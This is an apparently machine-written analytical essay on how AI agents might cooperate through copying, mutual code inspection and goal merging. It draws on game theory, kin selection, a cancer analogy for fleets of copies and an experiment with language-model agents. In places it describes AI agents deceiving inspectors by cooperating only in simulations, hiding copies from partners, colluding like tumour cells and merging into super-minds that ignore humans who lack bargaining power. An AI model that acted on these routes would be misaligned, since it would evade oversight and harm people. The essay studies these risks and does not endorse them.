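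Recognising copies could just as easily make agents less kind to strangers. Suppose an AI agent meets its own copies half the time and cannot tell them from other agents. Selection favours k = 0.5, so the agent helps everyone it meets, including strangers. If it learns to identify its copies, selection favours k = 1 towards them and k = 0 towards other agents. AI agents may be able to inspect each other's code, which would make copies much easier to recognise than human relatives.

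*Homo moralis* is not always kind, even to its partners. In an example from Alger and Weibull, two agents each choose one of two jobs. If they choose the same job, both earn nothing. Otherwise the agent with the first job earns 2 and the other earns 1. Suppose a visitor arrives in a country where everyone chooses the first job.

| Visitor | Choice | Visitor's average payoff | Local partner's average payoff |
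|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (k = 0) | Second job | 1 | 2 |
| Fully moral (k = 1) | Either job, with equal probability | 0.5 | 1 |

The fully moral visitor chooses at random because that would be best if everyone did it. Both sides would do better if the visitor were selfish, and an altruist would also have taken the second job. Kant's defenders could object that a sensible rule would tell visitors to adapt to local customs. Under the formula, an agent with k = 1 cannot follow such a rule because it ignores what its partner is doing.

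The theorem also assumes that the parties could have been in each other's place. Alger and Weibull apply it to a rich agent that can give money to a poor one, where chance decides which agent is rich. An agent with k = 1 gives away half the difference in wealth, because a rule of sharing would protect it if it turned out poor. An AI agent that will never be in a human's position gets no such protection from sharing with people, so the theorem, unlike Kant's principle, gives it no reason to treat them as equals.

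### Bodies and cancer

The cells of an animal's body are copies descended from one fertilised egg, so they begin with r close to 1. *Cancer*, a paper on the ecology of the disease, describes how most of them give up their own reproduction to spread the genes they share. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but it protects egg or sperm cells that carry the same genes.

Bodies still have to prevent cheating. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes five forms of cooperation that bodies depend on and cancer cells violate. Each has a rough counterpart in a fleet of AI copies.

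| Cells in a healthy body | AI copies in a working fleet |
|---|---|
| Limit their own multiplication | Make new copies only when instructed |
| Die when the body needs them to | Accept deletion |
| Divide the labour | Keep to their assigned tasks |
| Share resources | Use only the computing power allotted to them |
| Maintain their surroundings | Keep shared files and tools in order |

Cancer begins with mutation, which changes some of a cell's genes. Hamilton's rule depends on whether two agents share the trait that makes them help, so two cells can have nearly all their genes in common and still differ in that trait. AI copies can differ in the same way, because one altered instruction or some further training on the job could turn a helper into a free rider.

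Suppose a fleet contains 1,000 copies that always help, and an error makes one of them refuse. The copies meet at random, and each leaves a number of new copies equal to 2 plus its average payoff, with b = 3 and c = 1. At first a refuser leaves about five copies and a helper about four. After 30 rounds of copying, refusers outnumber helpers. Starting out identical didn't protect the copies once a variant had appeared.

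Bodies slow this process because cells with damaged DNA often destroy themselves, and the immune system kills some of those that do not. Each new body also starts afresh from a single cell. Shulman proposed something similar for emulations. Operators would test the saved version thoroughly and replace each working copy with a fresh one before its values could drift. If the operator of the fleet above restored every copy from the original after ten rounds, fewer than 1 per cent would be refusers by then.

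Restoring the copies from a saved version discards whatever they have learned, which was Hanson's objection, so a company whose agents improve with experience would be tempted to do it less often. Restoring them also can't fix a flaw in the saved version. A tumour starts in one cell and the rest of the body can fight it, but a flaw in the saved version is in every copy from the start, including any that police the others.

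Copies with altered values might also cooperate with one another. In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Athena Aktipis suggests that cells in advanced cancers may evolve to cooperate in new ways that benefit the tumour. Some may release growth factors that help their neighbours, and some may limit their own division to support the cells that keep dividing. Colonies of cells that cooperate like this could outgrow other colonies. Cooperation among the tumour's cells would then increase while the patient got worse, so measuring only that cooperation would be misleading.

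### How copies treat everyone else

For a partner that does not share the helper's trait, r = 0, and Hamilton's rule becomes 0 > c, which no benefit is large enough to satisfy. Selection for helping copies would therefore not favour an agent that gave up 1 to save a person from losing 1,000. It would even favour an agent that gave up 1 to take 1,000 from a person and give 2 to a copy, unless someone could retaliate. The Southampton programs that colluded in the 2004 tournament showed this pattern on a small scale.

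High relatedness among copies doesn't determine whether they treat others, including people, well or badly. Exact copying preserves the original's attitudes, so if developers train a model to care about people, a million copies of it will start out with the same concern. Shulman therefore recommended that people select, test and cultivate the earliest emulations for benevolence before superorganisms form. He also warned that fierce competition could force lineages to adopt changes that made them more productive but might alter their values. A lineage that saved some computing power by dropping its concern for people would still have all the advantages of cooperation among copies.

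## Verification: cooperation among agents that can inspect each other

A company knows that all copies of its agent run the same code. Agents with different owners can't assume this, but they could show each other their code before they deal. Hall had this in mind when he advised AIs to publish the part of their source code that sets their goals. Game theorists began studying this kind of mutual inspection in the 1980s and found that it can produce cooperation between strangers who will meet only once and have no reputation to protect.

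### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf. Each program receives the other's source code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz (2004) named the idea in *Program equilibrium*, but Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described the same kind of game in the 1980s.

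All three used essentially the same program, which later writers call CliqueBot. CliqueBot helps programs identical to itself and no others. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two CliqueBots help each other and earn 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets no help and earns at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

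This cooperation breaks down easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* gives the example of a programmer who adds a comment to the code. The comment doesn't change how the program runs, but the original program will refuse to help the new version. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that an extra space would have the same effect. So would writing "if the programs differ, refuse, otherwise help" instead of "if the programs match, help, otherwise refuse". Two companies that wrote their agents separately would almost never produce identical code, so CliqueBot adds little to the cooperation copies of one program can already achieve.

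A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to help, but someone would have to judge every program in advance, and the list wouldn't cover new ones. A better program would determine for itself whether its partner will help.

### Cooperation by proof

A program can predict another program's behaviour by running it. But if each program begins by running the other, each run starts another and neither program ever reaches a decision. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this by having programs search for mathematical proofs about each other. One such program, FairBot, helps if it can prove that its partner will help it, and refuses otherwise.

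When two FairBots meet, they always help each other, even though each one's decision depends on the other's and it seems equally consistent for both to refuse. Vladimir Slepnev first found the following proof. Let S be the statement "both FairBots help".

1. Suppose that a proof of S exists. It contains a proof that each FairBot helps the other.
2. Each FairBot helps when such a proof exists, so both would help and S would be true. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.
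3. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the formal system in which they search for proofs can carry it out too. The system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, says that a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
5. A proof of S therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both help.

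Löb's theorem does not let a formal system prove every statement, because for most statements the system cannot complete step 3, which requires showing that its own proof of the statement would guarantee the statement's truth. The FairBots can complete it because their code makes them help when they find a proof of help. The code makes no use of proofs of refusal, so they end up helping rather than refusing.

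If FairBot's formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never helps a partner that refuses to help it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same assumption to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues showed that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different formal systems.

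A program that searches through infinitely many possible proofs will never finish if the proof it needs doesn't exist. Andrew Critch's work, beginning with *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), deals with programs that stop searching at some maximum proof length, such as a million characters. They still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

### A program that exploits the generous

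FairBot also helps CooperateBot, a program that helps everyone. Barasz and colleagues considered this a defect, since FairBot earns 2 by helping such a partner and could earn 3 by refusing. Their improved program, PrudentBot, helps only if it can prove both that its partner will help it and that its partner would refuse a program that never helps. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but refuses to help CooperateBot.

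They defended this with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could have mutated and put the person in hospital but did not, so in a sense it has cooperated, yet nobody would repay it by going out and infecting friends. The example works because a virus has no welfare, or at least none that most people care about. An unconditionally generous person does, but PrudentBot would treat that person the same way as the virus. Barasz and colleagues note that concern for the virus's well-being would change the payoffs, and the situation might no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument therefore depends on the payoffs already including everything the agent ought to care about.

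Selection would favour PrudentBot over FairBot wherever unconditional helpers exist. PrudentBot exploits these helpers, the kindest agents in the population, and this makes cooperation among the rest more stable. In a population of FairBots, unconditional helpers do as well as everyone else and can become common by chance, as they can among tit-for-tat players. Once they exceed two thirds of the population, a program that never helps earns more than 2 on average and can spread. PrudentBots prevent this because an unconditional helper loses 1 every time it meets one, and so soon disappears.

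### Cooperation by simulation

Proving anything about a large neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI agents, may be impossible in practice. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give this as a reason to prefer programs that run their partners. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, had found a simple way to keep two such programs from running each other forever. His program, the grounded FairBot, helps unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its partner's program against itself and copies the partner's choice.

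If ε = 0.1 and two grounded FairBots meet, each run has a one in ten chance of ending the chain, so a decision takes ten runs on average. The last program in the chain helps, and each earlier program copies the one it was running, so the first program helps too. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, but here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

A partner that always refuses receives help with probability ε and so earns 3ε on average, while one that always helps earns 2. Helping is therefore the best reply as long as ε is at most two thirds, which is also the limit on forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat.

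*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that programs using proof can cooperate with programs using simulation. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the grounded FairBot occasionally helps a program that never helps, and the original PrudentBot would therefore refuse to cooperate with it. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The table gives each program's average payoff against four kinds of partner.

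| Program | Exact copy of itself | Reworded version of itself | Always helps | Never helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Grounded FairBot (ε = 0.1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.1 |

Simulation becomes harder with more players. A program with two partners has to run both, each of those has to run two more, and the number of runs can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go.

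### Unequal bargains and threats

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games that closely resembles the one for repeated games. Any achievable outcome can occur in a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum, which is 0 in the donation game. For example, Bob's program could help Ann with probability 0.4 if her program always helps him, and refuse her otherwise. Ann then earns 0.2 and Bob earns 2.6. Her best reply is to always help him, because any program that helped him less would earn her nothing.

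Programs more robust than CliqueBot do not remove this problem. With shared random numbers, the simulation-based programs of Cooper and colleagues can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player more than its minimum, including very unequal ones. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that in games with several cooperative outcomes, players using programs like FairBot still face a bargaining problem that the programs do not help solve.

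Threats can leave an agent's owner worse off than having no dealings at all. Suppose Bob's agent can destroy data worth 5 to Ann, which would lose Bob 1, and it demands 2 to leave the data alone. If Ann can't read the agent's code, she has good reason to ignore the demand, because Bob would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. If she can see that the code will destroy the data unless she pays, the threat is credible. She then pays, because she would lose 2 by paying and 5 by refusing.

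Ann could protect herself with a program that never pays, whatever code it reads. Bob would then gain nothing by threatening her. Both outcomes are program equilibria, and which one occurs may depend on who publishes code first and who can't revise it. Transparency lets agents make credible threats as well as credible promises.

Programs can also impose conditions that have nothing to do with how a partner behaves in the game. Barasz and colleagues point out that an agent can reward or punish any feature of another's code, so no program does best against every possible partner. One of their examples, TrollBot, helps a partner only if it can prove that the partner would help a program that never helps. Inspection alone would not prevent AI agents from penalising others for being honest with regulators.

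### Preferences that others can see

Program games leave open who writes the programs and why. Economists who study the evolution of preferences ask what agents would come to want if they could see each other's preferences. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the usual method, the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992. Alger and Weibull's work on *Homo moralis* also uses this method, but assumes that agents cannot see each other's preferences.

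In a 2007 paper, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya compared visible with hidden preferences. When agents meet at random and can see each other's preferences, only outcomes with the highest total payoff are stable. When preferences are hidden, agents in stable populations behave as selfish agents would. They play a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, where no agent could earn more by changing only its own action.

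Suppose a population playing the donation game contains selfish agents, who care only about their own payoff, and reciprocators, who value mutual help at 4 although their payoff from it is only 2. A reciprocator prefers to help if its partner helps (4 rather than 3) and to refuse if its partner refuses (0 rather than −1).

If preferences are visible, reciprocators help one another but not selfish agents. When reciprocators make up a share x of the population, they earn 2x on average and selfish agents earn nothing, so reciprocators spread however rare they are at first.

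If preferences are hidden, a reciprocator has to guess whether its partner is also a reciprocator. When reciprocators make up a share x of the population, helping is worth 4x − (1 − x) to a reciprocator and refusing is worth 3x, so it helps only if x is above one half. While reciprocators help, they earn 3x − 1 and selfish agents earn 3x. The reciprocators' share therefore falls to one half, and then they stop helping.

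| Preferences | Reciprocators' share | Reciprocators' average payoff | Selfish agents' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 60% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Hidden | 60% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Hidden | 40% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, selection no longer acts against reciprocators because they behave exactly like selfish agents. A population could keep its cooperative preferences indefinitely without acting on them.

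A few newcomers can make an inefficient outcome unstable by acting like everyone else towards the established agents while recognising one another and cooperating. Economists call this a secret handshake. It is very close to the mechanism behind Hall's moral ladder, and visible preferences give his argument its best theoretical support so far. They also support the claim that agents will hold cooperation as a value, because reciprocators gain when others can see that they want mutual help, so selection rewards the preference itself.

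That support is limited because the models usually assume that agents pick a Nash equilibrium given their preferences, a restriction that *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes as artificial. A selfish agent that could bind itself to FairBot's code would receive help just as a reciprocator does. If agents can inspect commitments as well as preferences, selection for agents that care about cooperation is weaker.

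An efficient outcome can also be unfair when the players belong to different populations. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) finds that if these players can see each other's preferences, the only stable outcomes are Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. There may be many such outcomes, including the one in which Ann gets 0.2 and Bob gets 2.6, because any change that gave Ann more would give Bob less. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that when agents can choose their partners, neither selfish preferences nor preferences for the highest joint payoff are sure to prevail.

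### When agents can fake their preferences

An agent that looked like a reciprocator but refused to help would earn 3 from every reciprocator it met. People sometimes give away their intentions through their emotions, but the ability to fake these signs can evolve too. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models how preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together. More sophisticated agents carry a fitness penalty. In some meetings with a less sophisticated partner, the more sophisticated agent can see its partner's preferences and make the partner believe anything it chooses about what it plans to do. In all other meetings, both agents see each other's preferences accurately.

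Heller and Mohlin found that an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from cheating is smaller than what they call the effective cost of deception. This is the payoff an agent loses by being more sophisticated, divided by the chance that the extra sophistication fools the least sophisticated agents. In the donation game, an agent gains 1 by cheating a helper. If extra sophistication lowers its payoff by 0.4 and fools the least sophisticated agents 30 per cent of the time, the effective cost is 1.33 and mutual help is stable. If it fools them half the time, the effective cost is 0.8 and deceivers can invade.

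Mutual refusal is unstable in this model even when deception takes few resources, because equally sophisticated agents still see each other accurately and can use a secret handshake to cooperate. The population may never settle. This result implies that cooperation among AI agents depends on whether deception or detection improves faster. Better detection makes deception less likely to work, while cheaper computing favours deceivers by making sophistication less expensive.

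Oesterheld recalls a tournament, held around 2014, of programs that could read each other's code. Many programs searched an opponent's code for particular words as a sign that it would cooperate. As he remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

### An experiment with language models

Language models can now write and read the programs that this theory describes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether models can tell from a program's code how it will behave. They gave models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were removed, and 84 per cent when random strings replaced nearly all the meaningful words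 in the code.

They then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. The agents had three kinds of instructions:

- Payoff maximisers tried only to get the highest score.
- Cooperative maximisers also tried to score highly, but without deceiving or exploiting their opponents.
- Deceptive maximisers used deception where it helped, including code that would mislead a reader.

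Each pair of agents wrote new programs ten times. Before each rewrite, an agent could study its opponent's previous program and the results so far, and the programs could also read each other while they ran. The two games were a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs and the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when its opponent takes one. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

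All three types of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents. Payoff maximisers and deceptive agents exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' programs. Only deceptive agents regularly wrote code that seemed mainly intended to mislead.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average scores into the replicator dynamics to see which type would take over. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers replaced both other types from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix.

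Their explanation for the difference is that the prisoner's dilemma has a simple cooperative strategy that is hard to exploit. The agents soon settled on variants of tit-for-tat, and their programs became shorter and simpler. In the Coin Game, a program has to track positions, coins and its opponent's likely moves, and the programs grew more complex over most of the experiment. A cooperative program that cannot retaliate effectively is easy to exploit. The models had also probably seen many descriptions of tit-for-tat in their training data and far fewer strategies for the Coin Game. The experiment did not separate these explanations. More capable models might write better cooperative strategies for the Coin Game, but also more convincing deceptive ones.

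The prisoner's dilemma result may come more from repetition than from inspection. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first of the ten matches and much less after that, relying instead on how their opponents had behaved. The agents' goals came from their instructions, so the experiment shows which goals do well in competition but cannot show that competition would create them.

### What an inspection would have to establish

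The theory assumes that each agent sees the program its partner will run. Barasz and colleagues described the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as the most artificial part of their setup. An agent could show one program and run another, so an inspector would need independent evidence of which program its partner is running.

Even the right code may be hard to interpret. The 88 per cent accuracy in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test was for published strategies, few if any of which were written to fool a reader. An inspector could run a neural network without understanding it, as the grounded FairBot does, but this works only if the partner cannot tell a simulation from a real meeting. A program that helped in every simulation and refused in every real meeting would earn 3 from a grounded FairBot, while an honest partner would earn 2.

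Code also does not reveal everything an agent knows. An agent selling a used computer may have noticed a fault in it, but its code would look the same either way. Di Giovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, argue that research on transparent agents has neglected the losses caused by private information, although greater transparency might reduce these losses too.

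A program game ends after a single decision, but real agreements can last for years. An agent that passes inspection today may later learn from experience, receive an update or get a new owner. Its partner would have to check how the agent can change and who is allowed to change it, or repeat the inspection before every important step.

Hidden copies are harder still to rule out. An agent could keep its promise not to compete with a partner while a copy unknown to the partner competed. Filan describes a tournament in which people could enter up to three programs and bet on the winner. He realised afterwards that the best plan would have been to enter two programs that cooperated only with a favourite, and to bet on the favourite. Someone who read only the favourite's code might have found nothing wrong. To detect such a scheme, an inspector would need to know about every other program the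 same owner controls.

### Whether perfect monitoring would leave room for honesty

Millidge expects many human values to disappear if AI agents overcome all these difficulties and can reliably read each other's minds, because the purpose of those values is to prevent cheating. He allows that this might be good. Few people would regret the end of fraud, and an agent that cannot deceive its partners harms them less than one that merely prefers not to.

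A disposition to be honest when unobserved brings no advantage to agents that deal only with others who can inspect them. If it also reduced an agent's fitness by 1 per cent, perhaps by using computing power, it would fall from 90 per cent of the population to 10 per cent in about 440 rounds of copying. The agents would still keep their agreements with each other, and nothing in their dealings would show that the disposition had gone. The loss would matter only when the monitoring failed, or when they met someone who could not inspect them.

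A person cannot read an AI agent's code in the time a transaction takes, and has no source code to show in return. FairBot cooperates only with partners it can prove will cooperate in return, so it would refuse to cooperate with nearly every person, however trustworthy. Oesterheld suggests that people could take part through their own programs, such as a charity publishing the code it uses to decide on donations. People could also have regulators or trusted software inspect AI agents for them. But this would protect people only if they could still refuse to deal with agents that failed inspection, and an agent that no longer needed their business would have little reason to submit to it.

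## Merging: agents that combine their goals

Two AI agents that have inspected each other still have separate goals, so each may have to keep checking the other. Merging would make this unnecessary. The two agents would replace themselves with a single agent that pursues a combination of their goals, so neither could cheat the other.

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed that AIs could merge their goals in *trade or merge?* (2008), a post to a mailing list about future technology. Dai compared two AIs with two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but their managers and staff may pursue their own interests at the company's expense. Dai thought AIs could avoid both kinds of problem by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average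 of their goals, then giving it all their information and property. Each would have to check the new AI only once, while they were building it.

One AI might hand over its property and then find that the other had kept its own. Under a safeguard suggested in later forum discussions, if only one AI hands over its property, the new AI acts exactly as that AI would have, so neither loses by going first.

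Dai added that minds unable to merge could each rewrite their goals to match a shared one, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. But agents with the same goal do not always act as one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when a model of one agent can replace a model of two agents that share a goal. Suppose two such agents score 2 if both use a new file format, 1 if both use an old one and 0 if their formats differ. If they start with the old format, they may stay with it because switching alone would lower the score to 0, whereas a single agent would choose the new format for both.

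### Bargaining over the terms

Agents have the most to gain from merging when the alternative is a destructive conflict. Suppose agents A and B both want the same 100 units of computing power. A fight would destroy 20 units and leave the winner with 80. A has a 90 per cent chance of winning and B has 10 per cent, so A can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 units from fighting and B can expect 8. These fallbacks add up to 80, so a peaceful agreement gives the agents another 20 units to share.

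The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing such gains, maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If A receives x units and B receives the rest, the product is

(x − 72)(100 − x − 8)

This is largest when each side gains 10, so A receives 82 and B receives 18. B gets more than its 10 per cent chance of winning would suggest because A also wants to avoid the damage from a fight. The same rule would give A 66 and B 34 if a fight would destroy 60 units, or 90 and 10 if it would destroy nothing. The terms of a merger therefore depend partly on how much damage the weaker side can cause.

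Di Giovanni and Clifton cite two explanations from the political scientist James Fearon for wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. The sides may be unable to commit to a settlement, or may have reasons to misrepresent their strength. Merging solves the commitment problem but leaves the temptation to mislead. If B convinced A that B's chance of winning was 30 per cent, B's share would rise from 18 units to 34. If B sincerely believed its chance was 40 per cent while A still believed its own was 90, B would expect 32 from a fight and A would expect 72. These add up to 104, so no division of 100 units could satisfy both. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as agents become more capable.

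### The weighted sum of utilities

The agents also have to turn their agreement into a goal for the merged agent. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows what form this goal must take under certain assumptions. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that everyone involved maximises expected utility. This means that they give each outcome a number, its utility, and value a gamble at the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In the case of a merger, the theorem also requires the merged agent to be indifferent between two gambles whenever both founders are. Its utility function must then be

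U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

plus a constant that makes no difference to its choices. U₁ and U₂ are the founders' utilities, and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the result with two gambles. In one, a coin toss decides whether both founders get what they want or neither does. In the other, the toss decides which founder gets what it wants. Each founder has a 50 per cent chance of getting what it wants in either gamble, so both are indifferent between them, and the merged agent must be too. If the merged agent assigns zero value to neither founder succeeding, the value it assigns to both succeeding must equal the sum of the values it assigns to each succeeding alone.

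Harsanyi used the theorem to defend utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should maximise total well-being, counting everyone's equally (Mongin, 1994). A merged AI could satisfy the same formula without being impartial, because the sum would include only its founders' goals, with weights set by their bargaining power.

A positive weight does not guarantee a founder any benefit either. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes two AIs, one that succeeds only if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips and one that needs 60 per cent to become staples. Suppose a merged agent would have an 80 per cent chance of success if it pursued the paperclip goal and a 78 per cent chance if it pursued the staple goal. With equal weights it would always pursue paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. A coin toss between the goals would give the founders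 chances of 40 and 39 per cent, which both might accept. But an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of its two options.

Dai concluded that rational AIs might agree to merge only into an agent that is irrational under standard decision theory. They could avoid this by tossing a coin first and then building an agent that pursues the winner's goal.

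### When the founders hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's formula can also fail when the founders disagree about the facts. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe and can pay a dollar for each combination they try. Each values the contents at 3 and a dollar at 2, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Acting alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its guess, which is more than the dollar is worth, so it tries it. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 from a guess and try neither. Knowing this, the AIs would refuse to merge.

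Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a merged agent must do if no other policy is to be better for one founder without being worse for another. It must judge each founder's prospects by that founder's own beliefs. It must also shift its weights towards the founder whose beliefs better predict what it observes. After an observation o, the new weights are proportional to

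w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o)

where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the founders' beliefs gave to o in advance.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. An even split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so Alice gets it all. Critch and Russell proved that no fixed weights could give both Alice and Bob an expected 27.

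Small differences in forecasting ability can compound. Suppose one founder repeatedly gives a probability of 60 per cent to what the merged agent then observes, and the other gives 50 per cent. If they start with equal weights, the better forecaster has 86 per cent of the total weight after 10 observations and 99.6 per cent after 30. A founder that cared about people could lose nearly all its influence this way to a slightly better forecaster that did not. The founder that cared about people would have accepted the arrangement because it expected its own forecasts to be better.

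Critch's result assumes that the founders know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If they first shared their evidence and came to agree, the weights would stay fixed.

### Beings whose consent nobody needs

Suppose that a third being, C, also wants some of the 100 units but could not win a fight. A and B can merge without C's consent. Every unit they gave C would leave less for them, so Nash bargaining between A and B gives C nothing. The table compares this with two other cases.

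| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B can merge without C | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| C can veto the merger | 78⅔ | 14⅔ | 6⅔ |
| C has no veto, but A cares about C | 76¾ | 18¼ | 5 |

With a veto, C receives a third of the 20 units that the three save by not fighting. In the last row, A values each of C's first five units twice as much as a unit of its own, and does not care whether C gets more than five. C's share comes out of A's, and B gains slightly because A now has more to lose from a fight. C wants the units just as much in all three cases, so what it receives changes only because of its power to refuse or another agent's concern for it.

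The weighted sum gives the same result for larger mergers. If the founders value C's welfare at a₁ and a₂ per unit, the merged agent gives it a weight of w₁a₁ + w₂a₂. With w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = 0.2, a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.5, C's weight is 0.18. If neither founder cares about C, C's weight is zero, and a founder that wanted to harm C would lower it further. This supports Beren Millidge's advice to align as many AIs as possible with human values, since a mind that emerged from a population of AIs would probably reflect what its members cared about.

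### Millidge's super-mind

Millidge expects AIs to form much larger agents than people can. An Egyptian pharaoh had to rely on generals who might seize power and officials who might keep the taxes, which limited the empire's growth. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Many minds might then join into a "super-mind", much as single cells once formed animals.

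Millidge argued that a super-mind would probably not have a goal as arbitrary as making paperclips, because AIs that did not care about paperclips would not join it. It would need to offer a "compelling shared value story" that all its members could accept. Millidge compared this with liberalism, which lets people with different aims live and work together, and noted that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

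A commenter on the talk disagreed, arguing that a paperclip super-mind could recruit an AI that wanted staples. If the staple AI had 1 per cent of the bargaining power, the super-mind could become an agent that cared 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples. Both could be better off, though neither cared about the other's goal.

This doesn't work if the percentages are weights in a sum. Suppose each unit of metal makes either one paperclip or one staple, and each AI wants as many of its own product as possible. A sum with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 is then largest when all the metal becomes paperclips, so the staple AI gets nothing. The merged agent could instead promise to use 1 per cent of the metal for staples. The weighted sum would also work if each extra item mattered less to the AIs than the one before. For example, if each AI's utility were the logarithm of the number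 of items it wanted, the weights would split the metal 99 to 1.

The commenter is therefore right that a merger does not require broadly appealing values. Each member only has to expect more from joining than from staying out, and that could be true of a merger that fills the universe with paperclips and staples. Later in the talk, Millidge mentioned Critch's weighted sums and accepted that some members might have more "equity" in the mind's values than others.

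A super-mind that wanted thousands of members with different goals could still benefit from broad appeal. Negotiating with each one might take too long, and a general rule that let members use their own share as they liked might be easier to agree on. But the rule would need to appeal only to potential members, so the super-mind would not need to win over people who had nothing it wanted and could not resist it.

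### Merging and natural selection

The evolutionary models in earlier sections assume separate individuals that leave countable copies. Merging makes it unclear what to count. If 50 of 100 equally wealthy agents merge, the result is one of 51 agents but controls half the resources. Measured by number of agents, the group that merged has shrunk from half the population to about 2%, even though it has lost no resources. Its members also no longer play a donation game with each other, because the merged agent moves resources to wherever they are most useful.

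*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes a similar problem with slime moulds. If someone cuts off the front of a slime mould as it stretches towards food, one individual becomes two and the payoffs change. Researchers have extended the repeated prisoner's dilemma to let players merge and split, but the paper argues that there is still no mathematics for systems in which the number of selves changes.

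Selection could favour merging at first. In the bargaining example, agents that merge keep all 100 units, while agents that fight keep only 80 between them. But each merger leaves fewer competitors, and Dai suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge until only one AI remained.

*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would always happen. In its model, players repeatedly form and cancel binding agreements, and an agreement can include groups that formed earlier. Heitzig proved that once an agreement covers everyone, it lasts, even if any single member has the right to cancel it. The players are certain to reach one if there are only three of them, or if they care little enough about the future. Patient players who can renegotiate quickly lose little by holding out for a larger share, and Heitzig expects automated negotiators to be in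 this position. It is still unknown whether larger groups could keep forming and breaking smaller alliances forever.

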